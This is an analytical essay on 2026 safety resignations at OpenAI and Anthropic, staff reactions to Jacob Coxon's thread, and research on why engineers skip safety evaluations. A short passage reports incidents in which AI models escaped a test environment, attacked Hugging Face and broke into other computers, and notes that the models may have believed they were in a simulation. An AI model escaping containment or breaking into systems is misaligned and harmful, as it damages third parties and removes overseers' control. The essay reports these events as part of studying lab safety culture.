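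On 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted the letter he had written to colleagues about his resignation. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls it cryptic because Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" without specifying why he was leaving. But he was unusually direct about self-image in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, where he wrote that people struggle "to truly let our values govern our actions". He had noticed this "within myself", in society and at Anthropic, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

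In his letter, Sharma described something close to the gap between conduct and ideals that the Moral Self-Image Scale measures. He blamed pressure and included himself among those who gave in to it, which makes the letter hard to resent. But he didn't specify which values had lost out to which pressures, so a colleague who wanted to do better would have had to guess.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned two days later in a New York Times essay. CNN (2026) reported that she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. She was criticizing a business model, and engineers don't usually choose how the company makes money, so an engineer can fully agree with such criticism without thinking less of their own morals.

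David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response, and that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

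Robinson argued mostly in the craft frame, although he also called the culture broken. He described an engineering method and explained why it will fail. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. That doesn't really answer his objection, because he was criticizing the method of improving them after each failure.

### Jacob Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had done the same job at OpenAI. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had led safety teams, he was criticising work he had done himself.

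CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon began by saying that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", AI that far surpasses people and helps build its own successors. He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private.

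He then explained why his colleagues at each company carried on. "At OpenAI, many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," he wrote. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. Coxon rejected the argument that less careful rivals justified racing, but he didn't doubt that his colleagues believed it.

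Coxon condemned the companies in moral terms but was fairly generous about the people in them. He accused many at OpenAI of not having taken something in, which is more a failure of understanding than a bad motive. The motive he attributed to Anthropic's staff is almost flattering. His harshest criticism of character was to call accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

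A small change in wording can remove a careful qualification. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) left out Coxon's word "many", which broadened the claim to OpenAI's staff in general, who "have not deeply internalized" the stakes. An OpenAI engineer who had worried about this for years could assume Coxon's sentence was about other people, but would have some reason to resent Nolan's version.

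Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. This is a moral appeal about a decision they hadn't yet made, but it is vague about what to do in practice. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never answered the most essential question, what anyone is supposed to do about the danger.

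In interviews, he was milder about Anthropic, his last employer. He told Axios that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up cutting corners or skipping steps in oversight (Axios, *Scoop*). He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify pushing ahead. In another interview, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

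A week after resigning, he criticized Anthropic much more sharply, writing that it had "largely initiated" the race to self-improving AI and had justified the race by "a belief in its inevitability". Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) adds that his specific disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative. The charge that Anthropic largely initiated the race is more serious than the one in the thread, because a company locked in a race deserves some sympathy, but much less if it started the race.

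### What his colleagues agreed with

By the next morning, two senior researchers at Anthropic had answered Coxon in public, and neither attacked him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a second post soon afterwards, he added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present-day AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power. When CNN asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to that post (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *Gambling with our lives*).

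Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks said companies build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks thought researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

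Coxon had made several claims at once, and the Anthropic staff who responded agreed mostly about the danger and much less about who was at fault. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone, and Marks confirmed both this and the explanation about competitors. The comment that Anthropic is "trying its best" amounts to a polite denial that it is acting irresponsibly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely shares Coxon's diagnosis but proposes to keep building AI. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay saying that pacing AI development does not mean halting training, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

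Most of the named people who agreed with Coxon worked at Anthropic, whose staff Coxon had described more kindly. According to paddo, two safety employees at OpenAI wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. People may find it easier to agree with a critic who thinks well of them, but Anthropic may also employ more people who already held these views.

### Who disagreed

The open hostility that reporters describe came largely from outside the two labs. Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon told Axios it was four months. Others called the thread a marketing ploy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about the industry, describes people scrutinizing Coxon's account data and personal circumstances in *One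 resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). None of Nolan, Lichtenberg or Lambert quotes a named employee of either lab who rejected the thread.

That doesn't mean everyone there agreed. The researchers who were still sure in November that people could always control AI presumably thought so in September too, though Wright reports that some of their colleagues wanted all new training to stop. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees genuinely share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority. Dozens of people in the industry supported Coxon publicly, according to the CNN report that Slashdot quotes, but the industry employs many thousands.

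The visible replies to a thread like this can badly misrepresent what a lab's researchers think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 agree with the thread and 700 disagree. If one in ten of those who agree replies, and one in a hundred of those who disagree, readers will see 30 replies in favour and 7 against, so the 30% who agree will make up 81% of the replies. People who disagreed may have kept quiet because few people want to attack a former colleague whom strangers are already hounding, or to seem relaxed about human extinction. But those who agreed also had a reason to keep quiet, because agreeing publicly meant criticising their employer while it prepared to sell shares to the public.

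A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that a majority of people in the field would say there is "some chance" of AI killing everyone. That majority could include both people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50%, and they would probably want very different things from their employers.

### Why so many agreed

Being an insider probably helped Coxon, because people take criticism better from members of their own group (the intergroup sensitivity effect), but it can't be the whole explanation. Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and far more senior, yet paddo describes the response from inside their labs as silence. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months and had come from its main rival, so his colleagues could have dismissed him as a newcomer, as Bremmer did.

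Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and he left two months short of that. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful the product is. (He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he wasn't free of financial interests.) But the timing makes the lost shares a poor explanation for the first replies. Nolan had already reported what Hubinger and Marks wrote by Wednesday morning, and Coxon talked to Axios about his shares that same day, when the thread had passed 115 million views. Unless his colleagues already knew about the shares, giving them up mainly made him more believable to everyone else.

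Blaming the race probably mattered more. Coxon presented engineers at Anthropic as well-meaning people in a terrible situation, so they could accept his account without concluding that they were bad people. The replies give the same explanation. Marks mentioned competitors, and The Next Web's article calls the situation a trap.

Blaming the race means blaming nobody in particular. An employee can agree in public that the situation is dreadful, feel honest for having said so, and go back to the same training run. Some of those who agreed may have done that, while others may have been willing to give up money for their opinion. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving, which sounds sincere, though nobody was in a position to accept the offer.

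The best explanation is that many of Coxon's colleagues already agreed with him. Before he posted anything, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Only hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, though he wasn't sure. Even in 2022, the typical machine-learning researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Coxon's central claim was about what AI developers believe, so his colleagues only had to confirm that they believed it.

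The summer's accidents are probably part of the reason they confirmed it that week and not in February, when Sharma resigned. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Hubinger's statement may be another part, since it is much safer for a junior colleague to say something once the head of alignment science has said it in public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already held because they see others revealing it.

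Lichtenberg discusses a different kind of cascade, in which people adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it. This describes the public better than the researchers, who had their own evidence. The thread reached over 170 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post and about one million for Sharma's. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

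If prior agreement is the main explanation, the episode provides little evidence about whether moral criticism changes minds, because few of the people who replied seem to have changed theirs. It does suggest that moral criticism of a lab won't necessarily make its staff unite to defend it. Coxon's later posts offer an easy way to test whether colleagues agreed because he blamed the race. If they did, fewer of them should have agreed once he said that Anthropic had started the race.

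Hubinger's candour also drew anger from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology. Newport found the reply more shocking than the resignation and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His anger is understandable, but researchers who admit the danger and stay may now expect harsher condemnation than colleagues who say nothing, and the next researcher in Hubinger's position might decide not to reply.

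### Signing a letter and staying

Employees can also speak up without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Gold and colleagues put the total at nearly 1,400 by September.

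Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, because employees keep their salary, equity and colleagues, and share the risk with more than a thousand other people. A signature is therefore weaker evidence than a resignation of how strongly any one person feels, but the letter is better evidence of what a large number of employees are willing to endorse. The famous signatories made it safer for junior employees to sign, but some people may have signed partly to fit in at a company whose founders had done so.

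The letter also let people voice concern without accusing anybody. The signatories asked the government for help with a problem their companies shared, and a person could sign while thinking highly of their own lab. The signatories raised a concern and left the decision to someone else, as many of Griffin's interviewees preferred to do. That may be sensible, since one lab can't control the pace of the whole industry, but it is also comfortable. Signing didn't commit anyone to running an evaluation, delaying a release or objecting when a colleague skipped a test.

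Even accounts of what the signatories requested vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* describes a request for a mechanism to help pace development, while Gold and colleagues say that employees urged the government to regulate AI and "rein in Big Tech". Someone might sign the first request and refuse the second, so a signature is not enough to show support for strict regulation, let alone for Coxon's temporary ban.

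Employees from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). AI staff told CNN that they expect to lose influence as models get better at AI research, because a company that can replace its researchers has less need to listen to them. If they are right, their threat to leave carries the most weight now, which gives them a reason to use it but also a reason to stay while they still have influence.

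### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted more cautiously in some ways after July, and both kept building:

- When they disclosed the summer's incidents, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).
- On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.
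- On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a more critical assessment of its own incidents. It admitted that it had been too confident in saying that its models believed they were in a simulation.
- On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed to his proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies.
- By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models.

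It is unclear how much the letter or the resignation influenced the companies' decision to pause some work. Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to the pressure that produced the letter. But they had also just discovered their models breaking into other people's computers, which was a good reason to pause even without a letter. Altman had also said in July, well before Coxon resigned, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

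Publication dates alone don't show what prompted a document. The assessment of 9 September must have been under way before the most widely read resignation in the industry's history, although it came out the morning after and looks like a reply. Gonzales reports that Anthropic had found a fourth incident in August and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others, too many to search overnight. Amodei's essay, published four days after the thread, is harder to judge. Coxon may have affected its timing or tone, or Amodei may have planned to publish it that week anyway.

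### Who leaves, and what they can say

People who resign in protest differ from typical employees. They are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, or have less to lose, or mind more about acting against their beliefs. They may also misjudge how many people share their fears, because worried people tend to confide in each other. Coxon told the BBC that staff still at the labs are frightened (The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026)). He had talked to many of them, but those who thought the subject was overblown had less reason to seek him out.

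Lambert suspects that the environment inside the biggest labs warps the judgement of those who stay, too, particularly about technical progress. His friends outside these labs commonly say that people inside, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy". If he is right, agreement between someone who has just left and someone who remains is weaker evidence than it seems, because both learned to think about AI in the same environment. Lambert isn't neutral either, since he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

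When Leike left OpenAI, the company had been making employees sign strict agreements not to criticise it, Fortune reported that month. We can learn very little from a polite farewell by someone in that position. An employee whose shares vest in a few months also has a reason to find a doubt less urgent until then. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

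Money may not be the strongest of these influences. In an online discussion, one Anthropic employee said their view of the company might be biased by their social environment, a stable and prestigious job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. The employee was fairly sure that the value of their shares contributed only a tiny fraction of the bias. The other influences, none of which would appear in a contract, are plausible, but the claim about shares deserves some doubt because people are poor judges of their own conflicts of interest.

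Public statements also tend to be staged to some degree. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, and Lambert suspects that he asked advocacy groups to help spread it. Lambert considers this normal and believes that Coxon acted in good faith. Still, the thread was written for the public as well as for colleagues, and a message meant to persuade 170 million strangers may not be the best one for a team meeting.

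The largest gap in this evidence is that it covers what people say and not how they work. None of these statements shows whether engineers at the labs run their evaluations, or whether those who signed the letter run more of them than those who didn't. An engineer could sign the letter, applaud Coxon's thread, and still release a model without its misuse evaluation. During his harshest week of criticism, Coxon also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. Sharma came closest to describing daily practice when he wrote about values that failed to govern actions, but he gave no examples.

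Some employees try to guard against their own drift in advance. One person at Anthropic wrote down a set of personal commitments before joining and added others as new topics came up. Some are hard lines that call for resigning if a particular event happens, and others depend on the person's best judgement at the time. The employee said they would quit if any of the lines were crossed. Nobody else can check lines that stay private, and soft lines are easy to explain away. But with a hard line, the engineer at least has to judge the lab by a standard they set before they had colleagues, shares and a reputation to protect.

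## Awareness without the authority to act

The engineer who released Friday's model may have known that the misuse evaluation mattered but lacked the computing time to run it and the authority to postpone the launch. In that case, none of the reviewer's three messages would help much, because the engineer can't do what the reviewer asks in any of them.

The main alternative to the self-image explanation is a structural one, in which most engineers already care about safety but lack ethical agency (the authority, time and backing to act on an ethical concern). If this explanation is right, labs should change deadlines, budgets and promotion rules, and needn't worry much about how engineers see themselves.

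### Compliance theatre

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) analyses interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. Their central category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and they report that it fitted every participant, regardless of experience, employer or speciality.

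They describe five mechanisms that keep awareness from affecting what a company builds:

- Responsibility fragmentation: engineers work on one layer of a system, often far from the people who use it.
- Compliance displacement: tools and checkboxes take the place of ethical judgement.
- Incentive misalignment: leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Financial displacement: commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over time.
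- Institutional skill mismatch: employers expect engineers to make ethical judgements without training them to do so.

The result is "compliance theatre", which University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) explains as organisations signalling an ethical commitment without consistently putting it into practice. Suppose a release form has a box marked "misuse evaluation complete". An engineer who tries 20 harmful requests instead of the planned 200 can tick it, the manager can sign the form, and an auditor will find the file in order. No one has exactly lied, but they still know little about what the model will do. One participant thought all the concerns about AI were valid but that "none of them get raised".

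Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concludes that training individual engineers harder won't make the difference. This goes further than the evidence and is hard to reconcile with the fifth mechanism. If engineers lack the training to make ethical judgements, training should help with at least that part of the problem.

A category that fits every participant also can't explain why some engineers act and others don't. To explain the difference, the researchers would need to compare engineers who ran the tests with those who skipped them. The university's announcement doesn't say how many engineers took part, but the team plans a larger survey that could include this comparison.

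*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* makes a similar argument about civilian AI research that ends up in military and surveillance systems. Researchers often can't influence how others use their work, so making them more aware of the danger doesn't give them control over it. The engineer with the missing evaluation is in a better position, because the model was still unreleased on Thursday.

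### Rising awareness, lagging support

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies supports the same conclusion with far more evidence. It covers research on responsible AI in industry up to August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they were partly reviewing their own industry. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without a formal ethics role could explain why these issues mattered. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue in that time.

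Organisations seem to have created some of this awareness themselves. Many American and British practitioners first took an interest when their company introduced a policy, and many Europeans learned about the subject through data-protection law. Privacy, the area where the law is most established, came first in all four papers that compared practitioners' priorities. A developer can be well aware of privacy without considering whether a chatbot will help a fraudster.

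Training was also inadequate. More than 120 of the papers report that even people whose job includes responsible AI often lack the expertise for it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. More time or a stronger conscience would not have helped them much.

Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which companies gave responsible-AI work a low priority. Responsible-AI staff had to work within the product teams' timetables and budgets, and leaders often pushed back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less time for this work.

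Practitioners in these studies had four main ways of persuading a team or its leaders to do more. They could make the work easier, point to long-term profits and reputation, show that customers wanted it, or invoke regulation. None of these is a moral argument. Moral arguments may fail, or practitioners may be hiding their moral reasons at work, a behavior known as "moral muteness". Many practitioners also warned that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance, so the arguments they use most may encourage teams to adopt practices only for show.

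The 161 papers include only two controlled experiments, so this research can't show what developers would have done with another week, that the craft frame works better than a moral appeal, or that framing is irrelevant. Interviewers who ask about barriers will mostly hear about the ones people can see, such as deadlines and budgets. Few developers would say, "I put the test off because I already felt sure I was careful," so if self-image did reduce safety effort, interviews would probably miss it.

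### Ethics staff and the launch date

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, to examine how practice differs from commitments. They use the sociological term "decoupling" for two failures. A company may have a policy that hardly anyone follows, or people may follow the policy faithfully but with little effect. Compliance theatre can involve either, but the second is harder to spot because everyone is busy following the policy.

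The ethics staff mostly found product teams friendly. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that nobody was antagonistic and that "there was more just this pressure to get this thing out". Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when the remaining choices were to rush a correction or delay the launch. Ethics staff who got involved at the design stage had a much easier time.

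Performance targets were another obstacle. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, worked on ways to slow some activity for safety. His team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, so each reorganisation could undo months of work.

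Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about their employers' responsible-AI teams. Of the six who replied, one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny, but a commitment can hardly affect a product if the product's manager doesn't know about it.

Kate, who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She used the craft frame instead, telling product teams she was there to help them make a better product, and found that everyone could support that. She needed this approach because she had no power to require changes. A security team that can block a release has less reason to worry about its vocabulary, and several of the ethics staff saw the formal checks in security and privacy as a model.

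Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that jobs focused on ethics fell from 58% of "responsible tech" positions in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance and regulation came to dominate. The number of ethics jobs probably fell as well as their share, since the field would have had to grow more than sevenfold for the number to hold steady. Compliance staff can do valuable work, particularly if they can stop a launch, but if their job is only to complete the paperwork, they will mostly just improve the company's records.

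### What product managers do without permission

Product managers decide what a team works on and when, so ethics staff and engineers often treat them as having the power. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs who used generative AI at work. About 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible practice. Smith and colleagues divided the practices into those that one person can easily carry out and those that need resources or training from the organisation.

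| Practice | Share who had done it | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 47% | Low |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% | High |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38% | Low |
| Improving transparency, for example through documentation | 31% | Low |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30% | High |
| Testing for bias | 30% | High |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% | High |
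| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 14% | High |

In the interviews, product managers said they favoured steps that didn't slow the product down or need a senior manager's approval. The most and least common practices in the survey fit this preference. Almost half of respondents protected private data, while only one in seven did red teaming, the practice most like a misuse evaluation. The practices in between fit less well, since bias testing was about as common as documentation. Red teaming may also be rare because many respondents used a chatbot in their work and had no model of their own to attack.

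Organisational support was associated with more use of every kind of safety practice. The largest difference was in red teaming, where people whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing it. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 3% of people without a policy did red teaming, an odds ratio of 14 would mean that about 30% of people with one did, or ten times the share. Leadership commitment was associated with odds 1.9 to 4.4 times as high, depending on the practice.

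Those are large associations, but the same people reported both the practices and the conditions, at one point in time. Someone whose job is to attack models is likely to know that the company has a policy, while a colleague in product marketing, the job of almost a quarter of the respondents, may not. Conscientious people may also choose employers with better policies. Introducing a policy could therefore have a much smaller effect than these associations imply.

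The respondents' complaints also suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. Seventy-seven per cent said that they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsible use looked like, compared with 46% who lacked resources and 37% who lacked incentives. The answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 27% also ticked "none". Telling people exactly what to do, as a good craft message does, would address the most common complaint without changing their incentives.

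### Speaking up inside a lab

Little of this evidence comes from frontier labs. Deng and colleagues list them among the places researchers still need to study, because rapid development and high stakes may produce pressures that other companies don't have.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The people who did talk may have been unusually brave or fed up, or may have already left their jobs.

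In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they mainly covered illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who reports a skipped misuse evaluation may be reporting something legal. Some of the signatories stayed anonymous, which lends some support to their argument that the protections were inadequate.

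A year later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. Publication lets outsiders check a policy, including engineers who are deciding whether to join the company. It doesn't show that employees feel safe using the policy, and the unpublished policies could still be good.

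Engineers may keep quiet about a concern for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. They may expect to be punished, or they may expect to be thanked politely and then ignored. Dave, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he had to blow the whistle. A rule against retaliation might have kept him, but it would not help an engineer whose manager listens kindly and releases the model anyway.

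### Different conduct under the same incentives

Engineers with the same authority and incentives often behave differently, and those with more authority don't consistently do more about safety, so organisations don't fully explain what engineers do.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He wasn't an ethics specialist and was more senior than most people who were. When the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team, he bristled. He said that the company was "well-managed" and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. But academics had criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times. Siva had authority but lacked awareness, or at least didn't admit to any, which is the reverse of the Manchester pattern. He may just have been loyal in front of a stranger. But we would also expect such confidence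 in the company from someone defending a good self-image, and it gave him a reason not to ask for a review.

Product teams also varied in how they responded to ethics staff, who met "deeply curious and empathetic people" as well as teams that reacted defensively, treated the issue as somebody else's problem, or acknowledged a criticism and said they wouldn't act on it. These teams are hard to compare because even within one company they can have very different managers and deadlines. The freelancers who wrote password code for the fake start-up are a better comparison because they had the same client and task. A few of them stored the passwords securely without being asked, while others did not.

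Some safety steps take almost no effort. Asking about a model's limitations takes one email, but 62% of Smith and colleagues' respondents didn't report doing it. Some may have had no reason to ask, and others may not have known what to ask. Still, a lack of authority is a weak excuse for not sending an email. The engineer with the Friday deadline could also have written "misuse evaluation not run" in the release notes. This would have taken no computing time, though it might have annoyed the manager.

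Some people speak up even though they have more to lose than others. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that the people most invested in ethics work tended to come from marginalised groups. Ali and colleagues found that these workers also faced some of the greatest risks when they spoke up. If only incentives mattered, we would expect them to keep quiet. Ayesha's explanation was that the work "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination, which sounds much more like moral identity than a response to incentives. However, nearly everyone in the study had chosen to work on ethics, so it mostly missed people who had kept quiet for fear of the consequences.

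These findings show that differences between individuals matter, but not that self-image is the difference responsible. The careful freelancers may have known more about security. Engineers may also differ in how much they risk by losing their job, since some have savings and others would lose their visa. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure moral self-image and moral identity in advance, then follow engineers with similar skills and the same manager through several releases.

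### An explanation that suits everyone

Engineers who say the organisation stopped them may be right, but the belief is also comfortable because it lets them regard themselves as good people who would have run the test. Caroline Jay, who supervised the Manchester research, says it is "not a story about bad companies or bad engineers". This framing is generous and probably helps get engineers to listen, but nearly everybody has a reason to accept an account in which nobody is at fault.

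People at each level tend to think the authority to act lies one level up. Many of the developers Griffin interviewed thought they should raise an alarm and leave the decision to a manager. Product managers told Smith and colleagues that they were guardrails who uphold standards set by leaders, not gatekeepers with independent authority. One of them, Peter, trusted that colleagues in other teams had already approved the tools he used. At the top, lab executives point to their competitors. Each of these people is describing a real constraint, but they can't all be right that the authority lies elsewhere, because companies do sometimes delay models.

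In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie criticise the excuses that come with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that nobody seems responsible. They also accept that developers lack support, so a developer can have a legitimate complaint and still be using it as an excuse.

Researchers could distinguish real constraints from assumed ones by asking engineers in interviews, "When did you last ask for more time for a safety test, and what was the answer?" An engineer whose manager turned down a two-day delay knows that the deadline was fixed, while one who never asked is making a convenient guess.

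### When wording can make a difference

The two explanations are easier to reconcile if an evaluation needs an engineer who is both willing and able to run it. As an invented example, suppose 80% of engineers are willing and 30% have the time and permission. If the two are unrelated, 24% of evaluations get done (0.8 × 0.3). The result depends heavily on the starting percentages.

| Change | Willing | Able | Evaluations done |
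|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| A better message | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| More time and authority | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Plenty of time and authority | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Plenty of both, and a better message | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The same improvement in wording adds 3 percentage points at an overstretched lab and almost 10 at a well-run one. An experiment on wording might find no clear effect at the overstretched lab, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that engineers' self-image doesn't matter. Managers at the overstretched lab should fix the deadlines first.

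Willingness and ability probably affect each other. A willing engineer may argue for more time and get it. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins offer a structural theory, but it includes a psychological process they call financial displacement, in which commercial pressure gradually reduces how much engineers care. Deng and colleagues likewise found practitioners who said that coworkers had given up on responsible AI for work with better resources. An engineer who loses the same argument at every release is acting against their own values, and may resolve that conflict by deciding that the evaluation was never very useful. After that, extra time alone may not bring the evaluation back.

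Self-image may also affect which incentives people tolerate. The research on stigmatised industries found that people who mind acting immorally are less likely to take work they consider immoral, so a lab's incentives partly determine which engineers work there. Among those who stay, a strong moral identity could make a bad promotion system intolerable, but confidence in their own goodness, or the lab's, could just as easily make it seem harmless. Nobody has measured these effects among AI developers.

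Engineers who want to challenge the incentives have little power alone. Brookings' *Researchers united* points out that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, since training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the company's leaders control the budget. When someone resigns in protest, a person with similar ideas often takes the job. But labs badly want to keep these employees, who could organise, as workers at Google and Amazon sometimes have. Someone still has to start, and the first engineer to ask colleagues to refuse untested releases has the same deadline and bonus as everyone else on the team.

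## Building safety norms inside a lab

A lab can make things easier for its engineers by deciding in advance what happens after a missed evaluation and who may stop a release. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have used similar arrangements for decades. Nobody seems to have tested them in a controlled experiment at an AI lab, so the case for them rests mostly on experience in other workplaces.

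### Blameless incident review

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but nobody warned the other airlines. The American aviation regulator then set up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots didn't trust the regulator, which could take away their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless it was deliberate.

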